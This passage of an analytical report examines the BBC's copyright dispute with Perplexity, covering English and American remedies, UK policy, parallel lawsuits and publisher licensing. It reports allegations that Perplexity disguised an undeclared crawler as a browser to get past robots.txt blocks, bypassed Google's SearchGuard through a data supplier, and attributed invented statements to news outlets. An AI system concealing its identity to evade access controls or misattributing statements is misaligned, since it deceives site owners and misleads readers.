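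Some British publishers have tried to set in advance what AI companies owe for copying their work. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) reported in June that 31 UK websites had added "Search-Only Contracts" to their terms, backed by the Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group. The contracts prohibit AI companies from copying and reusing content and set a price for doing so, typically £500 an article. A publisher that finds its work in a chatbot's answers is supposed to send an invoice and, if the company does not pay, file a small claim, which carries a fee of about £50.

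Such a claim may be harder than it sounds, partly because here too the text may have come from somewhere other than the publisher's site. English courts also expect particularly clear notice of an unusually burdensome term, and they will not enforce a charge out of all proportion to the interest it protects. The parking charge passed that test, but nobody yet knows whether £500 for a short news story would. The government's online claims service also requires the defendant to have an address in England or Wales, so it suits a claim against Google better than one against Perplexity, which is run from San Francisco.

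Publishers also want Parliament to act against crawlers that conceal who runs them or what they are for. Tobitt (2026), in *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping*, describes a proposed bill aimed at such bots but considers it unlikely to become law without the government's support.

### Injunctions and money

If the BBC won at trial, it could normally expect an injunction, provided that Perplexity seemed likely to infringe again. If it sought one before trial, the judge would ask whether there was a serious question to decide, whether money could later make up for the harm, and which side would suffer more from a wrong interim decision. The judge would also have to give weight to freedom of expression, and a claimant who waits for months has a weaker case for urgency. The BBC would usually have to promise to compensate Perplexity if the interim injunction turned out to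 be unjustified.

The BBC's demand for compensation could weaken its case for an injunction. If it would accept payment for past use, and had also been talking to technology companies about selling its archive, a judge might conclude that damages would be enough. The BBC's best reply is that harm to its reputation is hard to value in money.

Enforcing an injunction against an American company is even harder. The BBC might first need an English court's permission to serve the claim abroad. A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court, but fines and seizures have little effect if it keeps few assets in Britain. Many US states have laws for enforcing foreign judgments that award money, but these generally do not cover injunctions. The High Court can also order British internet providers to block a website that infringes copyright. It has mostly used that power against piracy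 sites, and blocking the whole of Perplexity over some of its answers would be far more drastic.

English damages normally compensate for a loss, such as an unpaid licence fee, although a court can add to them for flagrant infringement. Under American law, a copyright owner can instead claim statutory damages without proving its loss. These are between $750 and $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

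The BBC began registering its news website in the United States in October 2024. A foreign publisher can sue there without registering, but it can generally claim statutory damages only if it registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of first publication. The BBC could therefore still register the story in the Leeds example in time to qualify for statutory damages. For an older article that Perplexity had copied before the BBC registered it, the BBC would usually have to prove its actual loss or Perplexity's profits.

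Statutory damages under American law would depend heavily on how a court counts works. For 100 eligible articles, the ordinary range would be $75,000 to $3 million, with a maximum of $15 million for wilful infringement. American law counts all the parts of a compilation as one work, so if a court treated those articles as parts of a single registered version of the website, the maximum would fall to $150,000. An American claim would cover copies on American servers, which the UK Act does not, but the BBC would then face a fair-use defence.

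### Government policy

When the BBC wrote its letter, the British government was still deciding whether to change copyright law. In December 2024 it had proposed, as its preferred option, an exception that would let AI developers mine copyright works commercially unless the owners opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers objected that this would give their work away and leave them to pursue every developer, and during 2025 ministers backed away from that preference.

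In 2025 the House of Lords tried repeatedly to make AI developers disclose which works they had used. The government resisted, and the Data (Use and Access) Act became law without that duty on 19 June, the day before the Financial Times disclosed the BBC's letter. The Act instead required ministers to publish a report on copyright and AI and an assessment of the economic effects.

Two reports followed in March 2026. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee called weaker copyright "a very poor bet" as a way to attract AI investment, and wanted developers to license the works they use and be open about their use. In its report, the government dropped the opt-out model. It admitted that evidence on how copyright affects AI development was limited, and promised to gather more before reforming the law. The trade body techUK complained that developers would still need permission to train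 on copyright works in Britain and would go to the United States to train instead.

The opt-out proposal might not have helped Perplexity much. The BBC had already disallowed two of Perplexity's crawlers, which is roughly what opting out would have involved, and an exception for analysing text would not obviously have allowed a company to publish the BBC's sentences in an answer. The 1988 Act does not seem to have changed by December 2026, so the BBC would have to bring its claim under the copyright rules that applied when it sent the letter.

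## What the BBC, Perplexity and other publishers did next

The BBC does not seem to have carried out its threat. By early December 2026, no claim, settlement or licence between the BBC and Perplexity had become public, and IPPR mentioned only the threat in its articles from that year. A confidential settlement remains possible.

Matt Brittin, who spent many years at Google, became the BBC's director-general in May 2026. Perplexity, which had accused the BBC of protecting Google, might cite his appointment as support, but it came almost a year after the letter. In July Brittin told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the BBC should pioneer uses of AI in public service and could help to build a "sovereign" British model (transcript of *BBC charter renewal*, 2026). The BBC's chair, Samir Shah, doubted that the BBC could still afford to develop its own large language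 model, which it had been considering in 2024. These plans for using AI don't settle the terms on which the BBC would sell its journalism to AI companies.

In March 2025 the BBC had no licensing deal with any AI company but was planning new talks, Tobitt (2025) reported in *BBC to 'open up conversation' with AI providers*. In February 2026 the BBC founded the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights (SPUR) coalition with the Financial Times, The Guardian, The Telegraph and Sky News. The coalition's aim is shared standards for AI licensing, according to Tobitt (2026) in *UK news giants form 'NATO for news' group to control AI scraping*. It later grew to 36 publishers and affiliated organisations.

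### The BBC in AI answers

On 30 January 2026, IPPR published a test of how often AI tools used the BBC as a source. It put 100 randomly generated news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, with personalisation switched off, and analysed more than 2,500 links. IPPR's *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire* (2026) reports that Perplexity used the BBC in 36% of its answers, while ChatGPT and Gemini never did. AI Overviews used it in 52.5%, but Google produced an overview for only 61 of the queries, so the BBC was a source for about 32 overviews, compared with 36 Perplexity answers.

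The BBC's blocks seem to work against ChatGPT and Gemini. The BBC is Britain's most popular news outlet, so its complete absence from 200 answers is unlikely to be chance. At the time, however, the BBC could hardly refuse AI Overviews and stay in Google's search results. It could disallow Perplexity's crawlers without that risk, and had done so, but Perplexity still relied on the BBC for more than a third of its answers.

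This doesn't prove the BBC's main allegations. A link shows neither whether the answer copied any BBC sentences nor how Perplexity obtained the text.

Blocking also had a drawback, because a broadcaster with a duty to reach the whole public may find it hard to accept being missing from ChatGPT, the country's most widely used AI tool. ChatGPT used The Guardian, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, in 58% of its answers. IPPR wants the government to help establish collective licences that would cover many publishers at once.

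### Cloudflare's accusation

In August 2025 Cloudflare offered some evidence of how Perplexity obtained blocked pages. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine had indexed and told all crawlers to stay out. When it asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity gave detailed answers. Cloudflare concluded that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity switched to an undeclared one disguised as an ordinary web browser. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

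Perplexity denied the accusation and dismissed it as a publicity exercise. It said that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that an assistant fetching a page at a user's request is not a crawler. The second point concerns whether robots.txt should apply to Perplexity-User, but does not explain why software with a legitimate reason to visit would need to disguise itself.

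Cloudflare sells tools for blocking AI crawlers and charging them for access, so it had something to gain from the story. Its test was still more informative than anything the BBC has made public, because it used newly created pages that nobody had republished. Perplexity could have found republished copies of BBC articles on other websites. However, the test did not involve the BBC's pages.

### The lawsuits

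Dow Jones and the New York Post, both owned by News Corp, brought copyright and trade mark claims against Perplexity eight months before the BBC's letter. They sued in the Southern District of New York, the federal court in Manhattan that also received most of the later American cases. In August 2025 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case or move it to California, as Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Can't Escape Dow Jones Training Copyright Suit* (2025) reports, but she ruled only on where the case should be heard.

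In April 2026 a judge in the case ordered Perplexity to hand over seven more months of records of user activity, rejecting its objection that this would be too burdensome (Moreno, 2026, *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs*). The deadline for expert evidence was 19 October 2026 (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026, *Judge Polk Failla extends discovery to Oct. 19, 2026*). After two years, the court does not seem to have ruled on whether Perplexity infringed anyone's copyright.

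Three Japanese newspapers sued Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court in August 2025. The Yomiuri Shimbun sued first, claiming about 2.17 billion yen ($14.7 million) for some 119,000 articles. Nikkei, which owns the Financial Times, and the Asahi Shimbun then sued jointly, seeking 2.2 billion yen each. They accused Perplexity of copying and storing their articles despite robots.txt, and of attributing false information to them. The BBC had made similar complaints. The court does not appear to have ruled in either case by early December 2026.

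Encyclopaedia Britannica and its dictionary subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity in Manhattan that September. Bloomberg Law's *Britannica, Merriam-Webster Sue Perplexity AI Over Scraping* (2025) describes their claim that Perplexity copied their websites on a massive scale and "cannibalized" visits they depend on for revenue. In November, Perplexity asked Judge Jennifer Rochon to dismiss the part of the case about its answers. No decision on that request is known.

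Reddit sued Perplexity and several data-scraping companies in the same court in October over how they got past technical barriers. The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune brought copyright and trade mark claims against Perplexity in December, fourteen months after the Times's cease-and-desist letter. Those claims are now before Judge Loretta Preska. Perplexity has asked her to dismiss most of them, and she does not seem to have ruled.

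CNN sued on 28 May 2026, also in Manhattan, accusing Perplexity of copying more than 17,000 articles, videos, images and other works. It also alleges that Perplexity attributed invented statements to CNN. Bloomberg Law's *CNN Files Latest News Copyright Suit Against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes the response of Perplexity's spokesman, Jesse Dwyer: "You can't copyright facts." That is true, but CNN's complaint is about copied works. Perplexity has since asked the court to narrow the case, and there is no sign of a ruling here either.

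### Who makes the copy?

Perplexity's main defence of its answers is that its users, not the company, make any infringing copies. Under American law, a defendant is directly liable for copying only if its own "volitional conduct" caused the copy. In 2008 the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the Manhattan judges applied this rule to Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record programmes on its central machines instead of on a box at home. It held that the customer who chose to record a programme made the copy.

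In its *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026), filed against the Times and the Tribune, Perplexity argues that its answer engine works the same way, with everything automatic after a user types a request. It points to prompts that asked for a detailed summary of a particular article. In an earlier motion, it called such prompts "highly atypical, litigation-driven" behaviour, suggesting that ordinary readers do not use the product this way.

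If the judge agrees, the newspapers could still try to hold Perplexity responsible for its users' infringement. But Perplexity also relies on *Cox v. Sony*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision about an internet provider whose customers pirated music. Perplexity reads the decision to mean that a company is liable for contributing to infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or tailored its service to it. If courts accepted both arguments, it would be very difficult to sue an answer engine over the content of its answers.

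The comparison with Cablevision is strongest when the user names an article. A user who asks why the trains are running again has not chosen a BBC story or any sentences from it. Perplexity's software selects the source, and the model produces the wording. In May 2026, the Times and the Tribune made the related argument that Perplexity cannot blame users for the output of a system it built (Law360's *The New York Times Company v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2025)). Garhart (2026), in *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield*, thinks the defence may be both clever and unlikely to succeed.

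Perplexity's argument about the amount of evidence is stronger. It says the two newspapers gave no facts about infringing answers for 3,234 of the 3,240 works they listed, and only 11 examples of answers that resembled their articles. Publishers cannot see what other people ask Perplexity, but the user records in the Dow Jones case could show whether ordinary questions produce copied passages or whether the passages appear only when publishers try to elicit them.

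Even if this defence succeeded completely, much of the case would remain. Perplexity did not ask the judge to dismiss the newspapers' first claim, which is about copying articles to build its index and feeding them to a language model. It will have to rely on fair use against that claim. In the Dow Jones case, it has already argued that American law has long allowed companies to copy protected works into a searchable database. That may well apply to an index that sends readers to the original, but it is less clear that it applies to one meant to supply text for a substitute. By early 2026, no court had decided whether AI summaries are fair use, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries*.

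### Reddit and the route through Google

Reddit's lawsuit accuses SerpApi, which sells data scraped from search engines, of collecting Reddit posts from Google's results pages and supplying them to Perplexity. Google protects those pages with SearchGuard, a system that tests visitors to keep automated programs out. Reddit says it planted a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that the post's contents appeared in Perplexity within hours.

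The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law, prohibits circumventing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. Perplexity replied that it could not be liable for merely buying scraped data, and mocked the "daisy chain" of steps between itself and any wrongdoing (Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026)).

At the end of July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let the main claims against both companies proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) sets out his reasoning. The defendants had argued that SearchGuard did not control access, since any human could read the same pages. Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only residents. He also found it plausible that Perplexity itself had circumvented SearchGuard, because it allegedly set the parameters and ran the searches. He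 dismissed Reddit's claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment, which he considered copyright claims in substance.

At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so Reddit still has to prove them. But the ruling weakens an explanation Perplexity has given since 2024, that an outside supplier did the crawling.

The BBC could not simply copy Reddit's case. In December 2025 another Manhattan judge, Sidney Stein, held in a case against OpenAI that ignoring robots.txt does not count as circumvention under the same Act (Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* (2025)). The BBC would therefore need more than its robots.txt file to support such a claim. If Perplexity had taken BBC text from Google's results pages, the BBC might rely on SearchGuard as Reddit did, but it would have to show that it had authorised Google to protect its content. Reddit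 could point to detailed terms in its licence with Google. A Californian court had dismissed Google's claim against SerpApi because Google had not described such terms.

Reddit's allegations suggest one way BBC text could reach Perplexity. The BBC could not use robots.txt to block that route without disappearing from Google.

### What publishers could earn

In August 2025, while several publishers were suing Perplexity or preparing to, the company offered publishers 80% of the revenue from Comet Plus, a new $5-a-month subscription named after its Comet web browser. Perplexity divides the money according to how often people visit each publisher's articles, how often it cites them and how often its software uses them to carry out a task. It set aside $42.5 million for the payments. With publishers receiving $4 per subscriber a month, it would take about 885,000 people subscribing for a full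 year to raise that much.

This was more generous than the 2024 programme. Jessica Chan, Perplexity's head of publishing partnerships, had told Fortune (2025) that there was "no world in which Perplexity is successful but publishers are not". Yet all the participating publishers share the Comet Plus money, while *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that News Corp alone can earn up to $50 million a year from a licence with Meta. Smaller deals are more typical. Tobitt cites estimates that OpenAI pays $5 million a year to the publisher of The Times of India and $3 million to the Indian Express Group.

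CNN had agreed to join Comet Plus, and Perplexity named it as a launch partner. But the two could not settle on a long-term contract, and Perplexity later removed CNN from the announcement. Knobbe Martens' *How CNN's Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against Perplexity AI* suggests that the failed talks could hurt Perplexity's fair-use defence, because a company that negotiates for a licence seems to accept that the content has a price. Perplexity could reply that it was paying for access behind CNN's paywall, which fair use would not have given it.

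In Britain, much of the money on offer comes from Google. *The prisoner's dilemma* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that Google has offered most major UK news publishers confidential deals covering AI training, grounding and its AI Mode search. Publishers would probably do better if they all held out for a common price. But a publisher that refuses while its rivals sign loses both the money and the little traffic Google still sends, so many sign. SPUR is partly an attempt to avoid this problem, though its shared standards do not stop members from making their own deals.

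### A letter, a lawsuit or a licence

The letter cost the BBC little to send, and it put Perplexity on notice of the BBC's objections and terms of use. It has had no visible effect on Perplexity's conduct. There are no reports that the BBC received compensation, and nothing in IPPR's results indicates that Perplexity stopped using BBC journalism.

A lawsuit could force Perplexity to disclose where its BBC text came from, which the BBC cannot find out by letter. The Dow Jones case shows that this takes a long time, even for a company with News Corp's resources, and the BBC would be spending licence-fee payers' money on an uncertain result. The BBC may be wise to let American publishers test Perplexity's defences first. It has time, because English law generally allows six years to bring a copyright or contract claim and American law allows three for copyright, but waiting makes an urgent injunction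 less likely.

In a licence, the BBC could ask for accurate quotation and clear attribution as well as payment. Those terms would address its complaint about damaged trust better than compensation for past copying would. The risk is that more BBC journalism would appear, with the broadcaster's consent, in answers it does not control.

Other publishers have both sued AI companies and signed deals with them. News Corp is suing Perplexity while licensing its work to Meta, and CNN signed a deal with Google in the same year it sued Perplexity. The Brazilian newspaper Folha sued OpenAI, then settled by signing a commercial agreement with it.
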